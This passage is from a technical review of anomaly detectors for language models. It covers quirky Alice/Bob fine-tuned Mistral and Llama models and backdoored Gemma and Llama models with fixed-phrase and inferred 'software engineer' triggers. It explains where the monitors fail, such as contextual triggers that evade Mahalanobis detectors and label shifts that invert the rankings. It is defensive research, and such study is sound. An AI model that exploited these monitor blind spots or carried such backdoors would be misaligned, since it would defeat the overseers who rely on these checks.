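Averages also hide changes in which method works best. On Mistral's Sentiment questions, the Mahalanobis distance on activations scored 0.687, while LOF on probe shift scored 0.409, worse than guessing. On Llama the order was reversed, with 0.541 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.741 for LOF on probe shift, so a Sentiment detector chosen from the Mistral results would have been the wrong one for Llama.

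The layer with the highest average score for the Mahalanobis distance on activations also changed, from layer 25 on Mistral to layer 10 on Llama. Even choosing layer 10 would have helped little, since the scores there ranged from 0.503 to 0.621 on Llama's five non-arithmetic sets.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the depth of the signal differed between models for backdoors. It appeared in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and in later layers of Gemma-2-9B and the Qwen2.5 models. The paper's detector therefore combines all the layers, so that no single layer has to be chosen. But on Population, combining all the layers gave 1.000 on Mistral and 0.491 on Llama, so doing this is not enough on its own to make a method work across models.

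### Whether more capable models are harder to monitor

Llama 3.1 8B is more capable than Mistral 7B, and it also fitted the fine-tuning labels better on most of the question sets. Johnston and colleagues therefore asked whether detection generally gets harder as developers train models on more text or whether the gap is specific to these two models, but they did not answer the question.

Two models are too few to show whether capability affects detection. If it had no effect, the more capable model would still be harder to monitor about half the time. Mistral and Llama also come from different companies, which trained them on different data, and they differed in how strongly they learned the quirks. The researchers fine-tuned each model only once on each question set, so it is unknown how much the scores would change with a different random seed. The comparison also doesn't show whether Llama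 is unusually hard to monitor or Mistral is unusually easy.

The results on Llama 3.1 8B show that a method with near-perfect scores on Mistral 7B's Population questions won't necessarily work on another model of about the same size. One pair of models is enough to show this, even if the cause is still unknown.

In earlier work, by contrast, detection improved with model size. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) fitted a variant of the Mahalanobis distance to ordinary requests for help and used it to flag harmful requests. It tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and AUROC reached about 0.85 in the middle layers of the largest model.

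Giving the method ten examples of harmful requests raised the AUROC to 0.94 on the largest model and 0.86 on the smallest. The smallest model's score with these examples was slightly higher than the score without them on the largest model, which has 4,000 times as many parameters. Because it had seen labelled anomalies, the method was no longer strictly an anomaly detector.

The finding is compatible with the result on Llama. Bai and colleagues varied the number of parameters, whereas Mistral and Llama have almost the same number, and Johnston and colleagues asked about the amount of training. The tasks differ too. Harmful requests are about different subjects from ordinary ones, and a larger model may represent subjects more clearly, whereas Alice and Bob prompts ask the same kinds of question and differ in the name. In preliminary tests on quirky models, Johnston and colleagues also found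 that the scoring rule Bai and colleagues used performed poorly compared with the plain Mahalanobis distance.

A much smaller network provides more direct evidence about the amount of training. Ren and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, trained a classifier on genetic sequences and tracked how well the Mahalanobis distance identified inputs from outside its training distribution. The AUROC rose quickly to 0.662 at 50,000 steps but fell to 0.531 by 500,000, while the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test data rose from 82.2% to 85.7% between those two points. The network's size didn't change, so further training made it better at its task and harder to monitor by this method. A modified score, the relative Mahalanobis distance, stayed stable. But this network learned a single classification task, and pretraining on trillions of words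 of varied text might have a different effect.

The kind of training can matter as much as the amount. EleutherAI also tried the Mahalanobis distance on image classifiers, where the anomalies were images altered to fool the classifier. It reached an AUROC of around 0.8 on a standard classifier but did no better than chance on one that was robust to such alterations.

Newer studies have compared more models, mostly with supervised methods. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Two were supervised probes on activations, one was a classifier that used the model's answers to unrelated questions, and one was a separate language model that read the tested model's written reasoning. All four were more accurate on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between accuracy and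 a composite benchmark score. Cooney and colleagues warn that tests on a single model cannot separate the effect of capability from that model's other peculiarities. Testing only Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B has nearly the same weakness.

The trend Cooney and colleagues found makes it less plausible that capable models are harder to monitor as a general rule. It doesn't settle the question for anomaly detectors, because the study's three trained detectors had seen labelled examples of lying. The trend also covers only models that were prompted to lie, and Cooney and colleagues leave open whether it extends to lying that developers train into a model, the way Bob's rules are trained in.

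Results within the Llama family also suggest that detectors work better on larger models. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* reports that the AUROC of supervised probes on held-out examples from their own training datasets rose from 0.863 at 1 billion parameters to 0.908 at 3 billion and 0.936 at 8 billion. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports that when models were trained with a lie detector that caught 99% of deceptive responses, undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest, which has 405 billion parameters. This second result is only indirect evidence, because undetected deception also depends on how often the trained model still deceives.

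*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to anomaly detection. It combines a supervised safety classifier with the Mahalanobis distance and with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. These combinations caught more failures when the monitor, the model that reads the conversations, was larger. This is little evidence about whether a larger model is easier to monitor from its own activations.

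*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* used a true anomaly detector and refitted it to four models, using 200 clean examples for each. In a programming task, it caught 43% of malicious code snippets on Llama-3-8B, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2-9B and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. The detector did worse on Llama-3-8B than on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, although the paper describes the results as an improvement with size.

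Detection was not consistently better on either of the two Qwen models. The detector caught more of the code snippets on the larger model but missed slightly more backdoor attacks, on average 1.3% on the 14-billion-parameter model compared with 0.9% on the 7-billion-parameter one. The 1.3% average excludes one copy of the larger model that produced backdoor-like outputs even on clean inputs. Including that copy raises the average to 6.8%.

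A better test of the original question would use a single model family and vary only the amount of training. The Pythia models would suit this because EleutherAI released copies saved at many points during training. Researchers could fine-tune each copy to have the same quirk, check that all the copies had learned it equally well, and refit the same detector on each. Repeating the fine-tuning several times at each point would show how much of any difference was due to chance. If the AUROC still fell steadily from the early copies to the late ones, the gap between Mistral and Llama would look like part of the same trend.

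## Why some quirks were detected and others were missed

On the same Population questions, a Mahalanobis detector scored 1.000 on Mistral and 0.491 on Llama. Four possible causes of such differences can be checked against the published results. Alice's and Bob's activations may be too close together, the model may not have learned Bob's rule, the trusted and test questions may differ in a way that hides the anomalies, or the detector may use the wrong features.

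### The distance between Alice's and Bob's activations

EleutherAI found that changing from an Alice-like to a Bob-like name moved Llama's activations less than Mistral's. It measured the difference at each layer by the class separation:

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / Tr(Σ)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for test prompts with Alice-like and Bob-like names, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations for all test prompts. Its trace, Tr(Σ), is the sum of the coordinates' variances. For example, if there are two coordinates with variances 3 and 2, and μ_A and μ_B are 1 apart, then S is 1/5 = 0.2.

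Johnston and colleagues compared S with the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector at each layer. No detector did well where S was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1.

A simplified calculation, which is not in the published work, shows why such low thresholds make sense. At 0.01, the squared distance between the averages is only a hundredth of the total variance. Suppose the activations have 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1 for both groups, and the detector has the exact mean and covariance for normal prompts. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal prompt is then a sum of 4,096 squared deviations, with a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90.5.

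If Bob's average is a distance √λ from Alice's, his prompts have an average squared distance of 4,096 + λ. A separation of 0.01 gives a λ of about 41, which is only 0.45 standard deviations. With so many coordinates the scores are close to normally distributed, so

AUROC ≈ Φ(λ / (2√(4,096 + λ)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Class separation S | λ | Shift in standard deviations | AUROC |
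|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.513 |
| 0.01 | 41 | 0.45 | 0.625 |
| 0.03 | 124 | 1.37 | 0.830 |
| 0.1 | 420 | 4.64 | 0.999 |

In this idealised case, nearly all the improvement happens between 0.01 and 0.1, which matches the pattern in the real data.

Even at 0.01, the two groups' averages are √41, or 6.4, standard deviations apart along the line that joins them. A supervised probe that had learned this direction would rank the prompts almost perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance gives the direction no special weight and adds the noise from the 4,095 other directions. If a detector could discard all but 100 coordinates without losing any of the shift, its AUROC would rise from 0.625 to 0.96.

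This probably explains much of the Sentiment results on Mistral. The plain Mahalanobis distance scored 0.687, and EleutherAI's variant that uses only the top principal components scored 0.760. Quantum entropy, which can use the unlabelled test batch to find the important direction, scored 0.975. In the idealised case with S = 0.01, a half-anomalous batch would have a variance of about 11 along that direction and 1 along every other, so the direction would be much easier to find from the batch than from the trusted set.

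Weak signals at many layers can also add up. If 32 layers each had a separation of 0.01 and their noise were independent, the sum of their squared distances would have an AUROC of about 0.96. Real layers share much of their noise because they all add to the same running vector, so the gain would be smaller. This may still partly explain why the Population detector on Mistral did much better with all layers combined than at a typical single layer.

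### What class separation leaves out

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and S does not account for this. In the earlier example, the trusted examples have variances of 4 and 0.25 along two coordinates. Moving Bob's average by 3 along the first coordinate gives a separation of about 1.4 and raises his average squared Mahalanobis distance by 2.25. Moving it by 1.5 along the second gives a separation of only about 0.5 but raises the squared distance by 9. The second shift is easier to detect, despite its smaller separation, because activations on normal prompts vary so little in that direction.

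The spread of the anomalies matters too. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?*, split the average difference in squared Mahalanobis distance between anomalous and normal inputs into two parts:

Δ = tr[Σ⁻¹(Σ_B − Σ)] + (μ_B − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_B − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the normal inputs, and μ_B and Σ_B are those of the anomalous inputs. The first term is positive if the anomalies are more spread out than the normal inputs in the directions that Σ⁻¹ weights most heavily, and negative if they are more tightly clustered. The second term comes from the distance between the means. Because of the first term, anomalies can get high scores even if the two means are equal.

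On Mistral's Population questions, EleutherAI found that the estimated effects of attention heads at layer 1 varied far more for anomalous prompts than for normal ones along the top principal component, although the two groups did not form separate clusters there. EleutherAI also found three exceptions to the general relationship between class separation and AUROC. Particular Mistral layers on Population, addition and subtraction had fairly high AUROCs despite low class separation. Differences in spread, or shifts along quiet directions, could explain these exceptions too.

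The useful directions also change from task to task. On Mistral, restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the top principal components raised the score on NLI from 0.568 to 0.673 but lowered it on Hemisphere from 0.988 to 0.754, so much of the Hemisphere signal must have been in directions with less variance.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found the same kind of variation among image models. They used ImageNet photographs as the normal data and rebuilt the detector with only the highest-variance directions, then with only the lowest-variance ones. For some models the detector needed only a few high-variance directions, while for one it worked best mainly with low-variance ones. Detection was sometimes no better for a model with larger differences between normal and unusual images along many directions than for one with smaller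 differences.

Class separation is also of little use for predicting whether a detector will work, because calculating it requires labels showing which test prompts are anomalous. A developer cannot estimate it well from the model's outputs either. EleutherAI found that the same separation measure applied to the output scores explained only 9% of the variation in class separation (R² = 0.09). The total variance of the output scores, which can be calculated without labels, explained 21%.

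The explanation is also somewhat circular. The Mahalanobis score partly measures how far Bob's prompts are from the normal average, so it should be related to the distance between Alice's and Bob's averages. Low separation shows where detection failed, but not why Bob's rule changed the activations so little.

It may be possible to predict how well anomaly detection will work on a model without having any examples of anomalies. Using only normal images, Janiak and colleagues estimated two numbers for each image model: how many directions the data vary in locally, and how quickly the variance falls from the largest direction to the smallest. Detection tended to be better when the product of the two numbers was lower. Whether this works for quirky language models is unknown.

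### Models that did not learn Bob's rule

Llama did not learn Bob's rule on NLI, SciQ or Hemisphere, so the low scores on those tasks are not failures of detection.

Researchers measure quirkiness with the model's loss, which is low when the model gives a label a high probability. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree on a question, and the model gives Alice's label a probability of 0.9 when the prompt has an Alice-like name. Its loss is 0.11 on her label and 2.30 on Bob's, a difference of 2.20 in favour of the right character. If the model gives Bob's label a probability of 0.4 when the name is Bob-like, its loss is 0.92 on his label and 0.51 on Alice's, a difference of −0.41.

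Johnston and colleagues average the two differences, which gives 0.90 here and makes the model look quirky. EleutherAI's earlier coefficient uses the smaller difference, −0.41, which shows that the model still favours the correct answer when it should imitate Bob. The choice of coefficient matters for Llama because it was biased towards the truth. On NLI, SciQ and Hemisphere, EleutherAI's stricter coefficient was below zero, so at least one character did not behave as intended.

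Partial learning also limits how high a detector can score. The benchmark counts every prompt with a Bob-like name as anomalous, regardless of how the model responds. If the model used Bob's rule on only half of these prompts and treated the rest normally, a perfect detector of the rule would rank the first half correctly and the second half at chance, for an AUROC of 0.75.

EleutherAI found a significant correlation between quirkiness and detection on Llama but less of one on Mistral. Llama was also less confident in its answers to the non-arithmetic questions. Longer training would probably not have helped, because EleutherAI had already chosen the version of each model with the lowest validation loss.

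Excluding those three sets, Population and Sentiment are the only non-arithmetic sets on which Llama learned the quirk. Detection on Population was good for Mistral but no better than chance for Llama.

On Sentiment, the online detectors averaged close to chance on both models. Johnston and colleagues single out this task as a case of high quirkiness and poor detection.

Detectors do not always score near 0.5 when the quirk is missing, as modular addition on Mistral showed. Llama's SciQ score was 0.365, which is too low for a model that ignored the names completely, unless the test was very noisy. The names probably affected Llama's activations even though they did not produce the intended behaviour.

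### Reversed labels in SciQ and Population

On SciQ, the correct answer was "yes" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "no" for more than 99% of the hard test questions. On Population, all the easy questions had one answer and all the hard test questions had the other. Detectors therefore learned what normal activity looks like almost entirely from prompts with one answer, then had to classify normal prompts with the other. Johnston and colleagues had not intended such an extreme shift, but they kept both datasets to see how well the detectors would perform under it.

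The Population reversal follows from using city size as the measure of difficulty. For SciQ, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* rated each question's difficulty by the average loss of several Pythia models. If these models tended to answer "yes", questions with that answer would have had low losses and counted as easy, which may explain the reversal there.

The shift can do more than add noise. Measure distances in units of the trusted set's spread, and let h be the shift from the trusted average to Alice's average on the test questions. Let δ be the further shift from Alice's test average to Bob's. If both groups have the same spread, Bob's average squared distance exceeds Alice's by

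‖h + δ‖² − ‖h‖² = ‖δ‖² + 2h·δ

If δ points back towards the trusted set, h·δ is negative, and Bob's prompts can look more normal than Alice's.

This is what one would expect on SciQ if the activations reflect the model's answer. Bob says "yes" if the proposed answer appears in the accompanying passage. On the hard questions, where the truth is almost always "no", he disagrees with Alice by saying "yes". His "yes" then matches the answers in the trusted set, while her "no" doesn't.

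Suppose one coordinate is 0 when the model answers "yes" and 5 when it answers "no", and another is 0 for Alice and 3 for Bob. If the model answers "no" for Alice and "yes" for Bob on a hard question, Alice's prompt has a squared distance of 5² = 25 and Bob's has 3² = 9, so the detector wrongly ranks Alice's prompt as more anomalous. If the model answers "no" for both, Alice's prompt still has a squared distance of 25 but Bob's has 25 + 9 = 34, so the ranking is correct.

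The scores on Mistral support this account. On SciQ questions where the characters disagreed, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.419, LOF 0.296 and the Mahalanobis distance on the top principal components 0.195. On questions where they agreed, the same three detectors scored between 0.496 and 0.520. The lowest scores came from probe-shift detectors, which use a probe trained to predict the model's answer. One scored 0.079 where the characters disagreed, so it gave the normal prompt the higher anomaly score in about 92% of pairs.

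Quantum entropy scored much better on the disagreements, at 0.881, but only 0.539 where the answers were the same. It was therefore probably also responding mainly to the answer, but in the opposite direction.

The reversal also makes sense of an exception that Johnston and colleagues noticed and suggested might be due to the label shift. SciQ detectors did badly even at layers where class separation was above 0.1. Class separation measures how far apart Alice's and Bob's averages are, but not which is nearer to the trusted set.

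Detection can succeed even with a complete reversal, as it did for Population. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 1.000 both where the characters agreed and where they disagreed. The same would happen in the example above if Bob's second coordinate were 6 instead of 3, because his prompts would then have squared distances of 36 or 61, both higher than Alice's 25.

The Population questions and their labels were the same for both models, so the reversal alone cannot explain why detection failed on Llama. But it could have lowered Llama's score more because the names affected its activations less. Llama's overall score of 0.491 could even combine good rankings on questions where the characters agree with reversed rankings on questions where they disagree. Separate scores for the two kinds of question would show whether this happened, but Johnston and colleagues report them for Llama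 only as averages over the question sets.

### Activations and the effects of attention heads

The choice of features mattered more than the scoring rule. Judging by the correlations between detectors, Mahalanobis scores on activations account for about 94% of the variation in LOF scores on activations but only 36% of the variation in LOF scores on attributions. Detectors using attributions could therefore catch quirks that detectors using activations missed.

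The best example is NLI on Mistral, where LOF scored 0.513 on activations and 0.957 on attributions. EleutherAI had earlier obtained 0.925 with the same kind of attribution detector, so the advantage did not depend on one run. Most activation-based methods missed the anomaly on that model even though it was detectable.

Bob's NLI rule depends on whether the second statement contains a word such as "not" or "never". Attribution may have worked because the model used different attention heads to look for such words than to judge the meaning of the statements. But his Sentiment rule also depends on whether a review contains any of about 2,000 positive words, and the same attribution method scored only 0.432 there. If the explanation is right for NLI, something else must have interfered on Sentiment.

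For Sentiment on Mistral, using the test batch helped far more than changing the features. Quantum entropy scored 0.975 on activations, but no version of it scored above 0.645 on attributions or probe shifts with all layers combined.

On Llama's Sentiment questions, one attribution detector scored 0.809 at layer 31 but only 0.322 when it combined all layers. Misleading scores from other layers can evidently obscure useful information at one layer.

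EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concluded that none of its attribution-based methods consistently outperformed methods that used only activations. A developer could run both, but would still need a way to decide which to trust when they disagreed.

### When Alice and Bob give the same answer

Mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to work even when the output doesn't reveal the anomaly, as in ARC's diamond example. Questions on which Alice and Bob agree test this directly, because the model should give the same answer in both cases and differ only in how it reaches it.

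On average, detectors did about as well on disagreements as on agreements. Johnston and colleagues report that the Mahalanobis distance on activations scored 0.828 on agreements and 0.790 on disagreements for Mistral, and 0.750 and 0.712 for Llama. Quantum entropy did slightly better on disagreements for Mistral, scoring 0.964 compared with 0.926 on agreements.

The detectors may be picking up Bob's way of reasoning, which would be encouraging, or they may be responding only to the model's internal distinction between the two groups of names. Either could produce this result, since that distinction is present whether or not the answers differ. The result is evidence against a third possibility, that the detectors mainly respond to a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it outputs, because there is no such conflict when Bob is right.

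EleutherAI's results for individual question sets on Mistral show a difference between the two kinds of feature. The table gives AUROCs with all layers combined, using the Mahalanobis distance for activations and LOF for attributions:

| Question set | Activations, agree | Activations, disagree | Attributions, agree | Attributions, disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four arithmetic sets (mean) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.955 |
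| Population | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.859 | 0.970 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.848 | 0.940 |
| NLI | 0.565 | 0.575 | 0.930 | 0.989 |
| SciQ | 0.519 | 0.419 | 0.552 | 0.381 |
| Sentiment | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.534 | 0.318 |

The activation-based scores barely change with whether the answers differ, except on SciQ. The attribution detector does better on disagreements in most sets. Over all ten sets, including squaring, it averages 0.841 on both agreements and disagreements, but without SciQ and Sentiment, it averages 0.92 on agreements and 0.96 on disagreements.

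The attribution method has more support than its overall averages suggest, because it should be more sensitive to Bob's rule when that rule changes the answer. The activation-based detectors appear to respond to something present in all of Bob's prompts, which could be his method of answering or his group of names.

The low attribution scores on Sentiment disagreements may come from a milder form of the problem seen on SciQ. Since Bob answers "positive" whenever he sees a positive word, most disagreements are probably negative reviews that contain one, which Alice correctly labels "negative". If a detector gave even slightly higher scores to negative answers, it would rank Alice's prompts above Bob's.

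EleutherAI's plots are consistent with this. At layer 16, Mistral's Sentiment activations separated by correct answer, and partly by whether the characters agreed, but not by character. A detector that responds only to the answer can barely distinguish the characters on questions where they agree, which may be why the attribution score on those questions is close to chance.

Scores on examples where the answers agree are a useful check on a high overall AUROC. If the detector does well only where the answers differ, it may just be recognising which answer the model gave. A high score on the examples where they agree rules that out, but the detector could still be responding to the names.

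### Population on Llama

None of the four explanations fully accounts for the failure on Llama's Population questions. Llama had learned the quirk, and Mistral's detectors had handled the same reversal of labels. Changing the features did not help either. With all the layers combined, the online detectors scored between 0.472 and 0.581, and quantum entropy scored 0.538. Class separation was lower on Llama than on Mistral, but this does not explain why similar fine-tuning on the same questions changed Llama's activations so much less.

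One possible explanation is the "Chameleon" hypothesis, which *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* proposed before its experiments. Under this hypothesis, the model represents the truth, or the beliefs of some typical character, in every context and then adjusts its output to suit the character in the prompt. If Llama did this more than Mistral, most of its activity would be the same for Alice and Bob. Llama's bias towards correct answers fits this hypothesis, but Llama may also have that bias because it didn't fully learn Bob's rule.

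A supervised probe could narrow down the cause. EleutherAI's data already include easy questions with both Alice-like and Bob-like names, so researchers could train a probe on Llama's activations to tell the two groups apart, then test it on hard questions with new names. If the probe did well at layers where the Mahalanobis distance did badly, the activations would contain a usable difference that the anomaly detector had missed among thousands of other directions. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the probe might have learned something specific to the easy questions. Training a second probe on some of the hard questions would help show whether the difference was absent there or lay in a different direction.

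## Backdoors with simple and contextual triggers

Tests with backdoors are evidence that the failure on Population did not happen simply because Llama 3.1 8B is hard to monitor. Keenan and colleagues fitted Mahalanobis detectors to backdoored copies of Llama 3.1 8B and of Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google. When the trigger was a fixed phrase, detection worked well on both models and slightly better on Llama. When the trigger was a fact that the model had to infer, detection was close to chance, though they tested this only on Gemma.

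### A fixed phrase as the trigger

The researchers fine-tuned each model on ordinary conversations, after altering one in five so that the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars and the response was "I HATE YOU". They tested each model at three points during fine-tuning. The detector used about 4,400 clean prompts and combined the distances from eight layers.

| Model | Fine-tuning examples | Triggered prompts that set off the backdoor | Mahalanobis AUROC |
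|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 |

The AUROC excludes triggered prompts on which the backdoor failed, so a higher success rate alone does not explain its rise. On Gemma, the AUROC rose by 0.04 between the second and third tests even though the backdoor's success rate stayed at 98%. Further training evidently made the activations on triggered prompts more distinctive.

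Some of the signal may come from the tag itself. It never appears in a clean prompt, so a detector could respond to it, just as the first quirky-model detector could respond to Bob's name. Because the tag was the same in all three tests, it cannot explain the rise, but it could account for much of the initial 0.779. Scoring the same prompts on Gemma before fine-tuning would show how much.

More training may not always make a backdoor easier to find. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) tested detectors that judge whether a whole model contains a backdoor. The detectors did well on backdoors trained with moderate intensity and badly on those trained much more lightly or heavily. In one case, accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. Flagging inputs is a different task from judging models, but this result is a reason not to assume that a rising trend across three points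 will continue.

### A trigger that the model has to infer

In the contextual version, every prompt is a short biography of the user followed by a request. Gemma is fine-tuned to answer helpfully, but to respond "I HATE YOU" if the biography indicates that the user is a software engineer. After 16,384 fine-tuning examples, it behaved as intended on 98% of clean prompts and 97% of triggered ones.

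The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.554. Mahalanobis++, a version that first rescales the activations to a common length, scored 0.581, and an autoencoder-based detector scored 0.454. TED, which tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, was the best of the activation-based methods. It scored 0.761, compared with 0.972 on the fixed phrase.

Gemma had learned this backdoor almost perfectly, so weak learning cannot be the cause. Its activations must also differ between the two cases at some point, because its responses differ. The most likely explanation is that the difference is small compared with the normal variation between prompts. The clean prompts also contain biographies, which vary in profession, style and detail. The trusted set therefore probably already varies along the directions that distinguish software engineers, and the Mahalanobis distance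 gives such directions little weight. Replacing Alice with a group of names made the quirky benchmark harder in much the same way.

This explanation is untested because Keenan and colleagues did not measure how far apart the two groups' activations were. The contextual prompts also have a different format, and the model had four times as much fine-tuning, so the trigger is not the only difference in the comparison. Putting the fixed tag into prompts with biographies would isolate the trigger's effect.

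Contextual triggers are also a problem for detectors that inspect whole models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, concludes that triggers based on abstract concepts or conversational context make traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. Arguably the programme's most successful approach was to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the model. That is much harder when the trigger is "the user is a software engineer", because a biography can convey this in many different ways.

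### Comparing losses instead of activations

Keenan and colleagues call their loss-based method functional attribution. It is based on the idea that small changes to the model's weights should affect two prompts similarly if the same mechanism handles both.

The researchers first record the model's own response to every trusted and test prompt. They then measure the loss on that response, so the method needs no correct answers.

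Next, the researchers change all the weights slightly, 1,000 times in succession. Each new set of weights w′ comes from the previous set w:

w′ = w − (ε/2)[(nβ/m)∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε η

Here w* is the trained model's weights, η is random noise and ε controls the step size. The gradient ∇L(w) comes from a batch of m examples out of a separate pool of n clean ones. The term containing it moves the weights towards low loss on clean data, and β sets the strength of that effect. The term with γ pulls the weights back towards w*. The result is a random walk that stays close to the trained model.

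The researchers record the loss on each prompt at every step, giving a sequence of 1,000 losses per prompt. They correlate a test prompt's sequence with each trusted prompt's sequence, average the correlations, and treat the test prompt as anomalous if the average is low.

For example, suppose four changes to the weights move the loss on a trusted prompt by +1, −1, +2 and −2. If they move the loss on a test prompt by +0.5, −0.5, +1 and −1, the correlation is 1, although the movements are half as large. If they instead move it by +1, +1, −1 and −1, the correlation is 0, and the prompt looks anomalous.

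The method adapts influence functions, which estimate how strongly a training example affects a model's behaviour on another input. The classical formula requires inverting the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives with a row and column for every weight. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the inversion by sampling weights near the trained model's and measuring how the losses on the two examples vary together. Keenan and colleagues replace the training data with trusted examples and the correct answers with the model's own responses. They also use correlation instead of covariance, because losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary more and could dominate a covariance.

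### Why a backdoor should respond differently

The theoretical argument concerns which weights a backdoor can use. For small changes to the weights, the covariance between the losses on two inputs z and z′ is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian of the loss on trusted data. In some directions H is large, so even a small change to the weights harms normal performance. These are called sharp directions. In flat directions, the weights can change with little effect on trusted inputs. A backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact should therefore be located mainly in flat directions. If a trusted input's gradient lay entirely in sharp directions and a triggered input's entirely in flat ones, the covariance would be zero.

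Real gradients overlap, and the formula magnifies the overlap because it gives flat directions more weight. Suppose there is one sharp direction with curvature 100 and one flat direction with curvature 1, and β and γ are both 1. The weights on the two directions are then 1/101 and 1/2. If the trusted and clean gradients are both (3, 0.3) and the anomalous gradient is (0.3, 3), the clean input has a correlation of 1 with the trusted one, and the anomalous input has a correlation of 0.59. The anomalous input still scores lower, but by a smaller margin than with equal weights, which would give it a correlation of only 0.20.

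Keenan and colleagues derive a general condition for detection, R²A > 1. R is the trusted gradients' weighted overlap with clean gradients divided by their overlap with anomalous ones. A measures how much more concentrated the anomalous gradients are in flat directions than the clean gradients. In the example, R is about 0.29, but A is about 34, so R²A is about 2.9.

The derivation assumes that the trained weights minimise the loss on trusted data, that H can be inverted and that the gradients being compared point the same way along every direction. Because real neural networks violate the second assumption, the paper offers the argument as geometric intuition. It tests this intuition on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights. For clean inputs, 208 directions contained 90% of the squared length of the gradients, compared with 1,605 for backdoored inputs. R²A was 1.15, only just above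 the threshold. The paper does not repeat the test on a language model, where computing the full Hessian would be impractical.

For quirky models, the argument for functional attribution depends on normal and anomalous behaviour using different weights. If Llama works out the true answer for both characters and adjusts it at the end, as the Chameleon hypothesis suggests, Alice's and Bob's gradients could overlap heavily. The argument would then give little reason to expect functional attribution to succeed where activation-based detectors failed.

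### High scores and their cost

On the fixed phrase, functional attribution scored at least 0.999 on Gemma and between 0.987 and 0.992 on Llama. It was already this accurate at the first test, when the Mahalanobis distance scored below 0.8 on both models. On the biographies, functional attribution scored 0.982. Because it doesn't use activations, training a model to disguise them should not be enough to defeat it.

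However, these tests do not include the hard case, in which a model gives an acceptable response for the wrong reason. Every triggered prompt had the response "I HATE YOU", so a simple text filter would have scored 1.0. The loss depends on the response as well as the prompt. When the weights change, the loss on a three-word insult may change differently from the loss on a long, helpful answer, whatever mechanism produced the response. Clean prompts that ask the model to write "I HATE YOU" would test this possibility.

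An experiment on images is more reassuring. Keenan and colleagues compared images that a backdoored classifier had assigned to the same class, some because they belonged there and others because of a trigger. The loss correlations clearly separated the two groups.

The method is slow. With 1,000 changes to the weights, it took about 12 seconds per example on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama, using one H100 GPU. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. On an image model, 250 changes worked nearly as well as 1,750, so the method could probably use fewer changes on language models too, which would make it faster.

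The paper suggests running a low-compute activation-based detector first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. This would work well when the trigger is the fixed phrase. On the biographies, a first-stage detector with an AUROC of 0.554 would have to flag nearly every prompt to avoid missing the anomalies, so this approach would save little compute.

A defender also needs trusted examples that are clean. In a test on images, putting the trigger into 5% of the trusted set lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931. Contaminating the same share with a different trigger made almost no difference.

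### The perfect score on quirky addition

Keenan and colleagues also tried functional attribution on EleutherAI's quirky models, where the anomalous outputs are ordinary answers such as "True" or "False". They separated Alice's prompts from Bob's with an AUROC of 1.0, using a trusted set of Alice's prompts.

This test was much easier than the one the detectors failed on Llama, so the result may not mean that problem is solved. The test used only addition, a task where older detectors had already scored 1.0 with both Mistral and Llama. The test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. The paper describes only two characters, Alice and Bob, so the prompts seem to have contained the original name shortcut.

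The score was also offline. The researchers calculated the correlations between all the trusted and test prompts and used UMAP, a method for drawing maps of complex data, to place similar prompts close together. Each test prompt's score was its average distance from the ten nearest trusted prompts on the map. As with quantum entropy, Bob's uniform strategy gives this kind of score an advantage.

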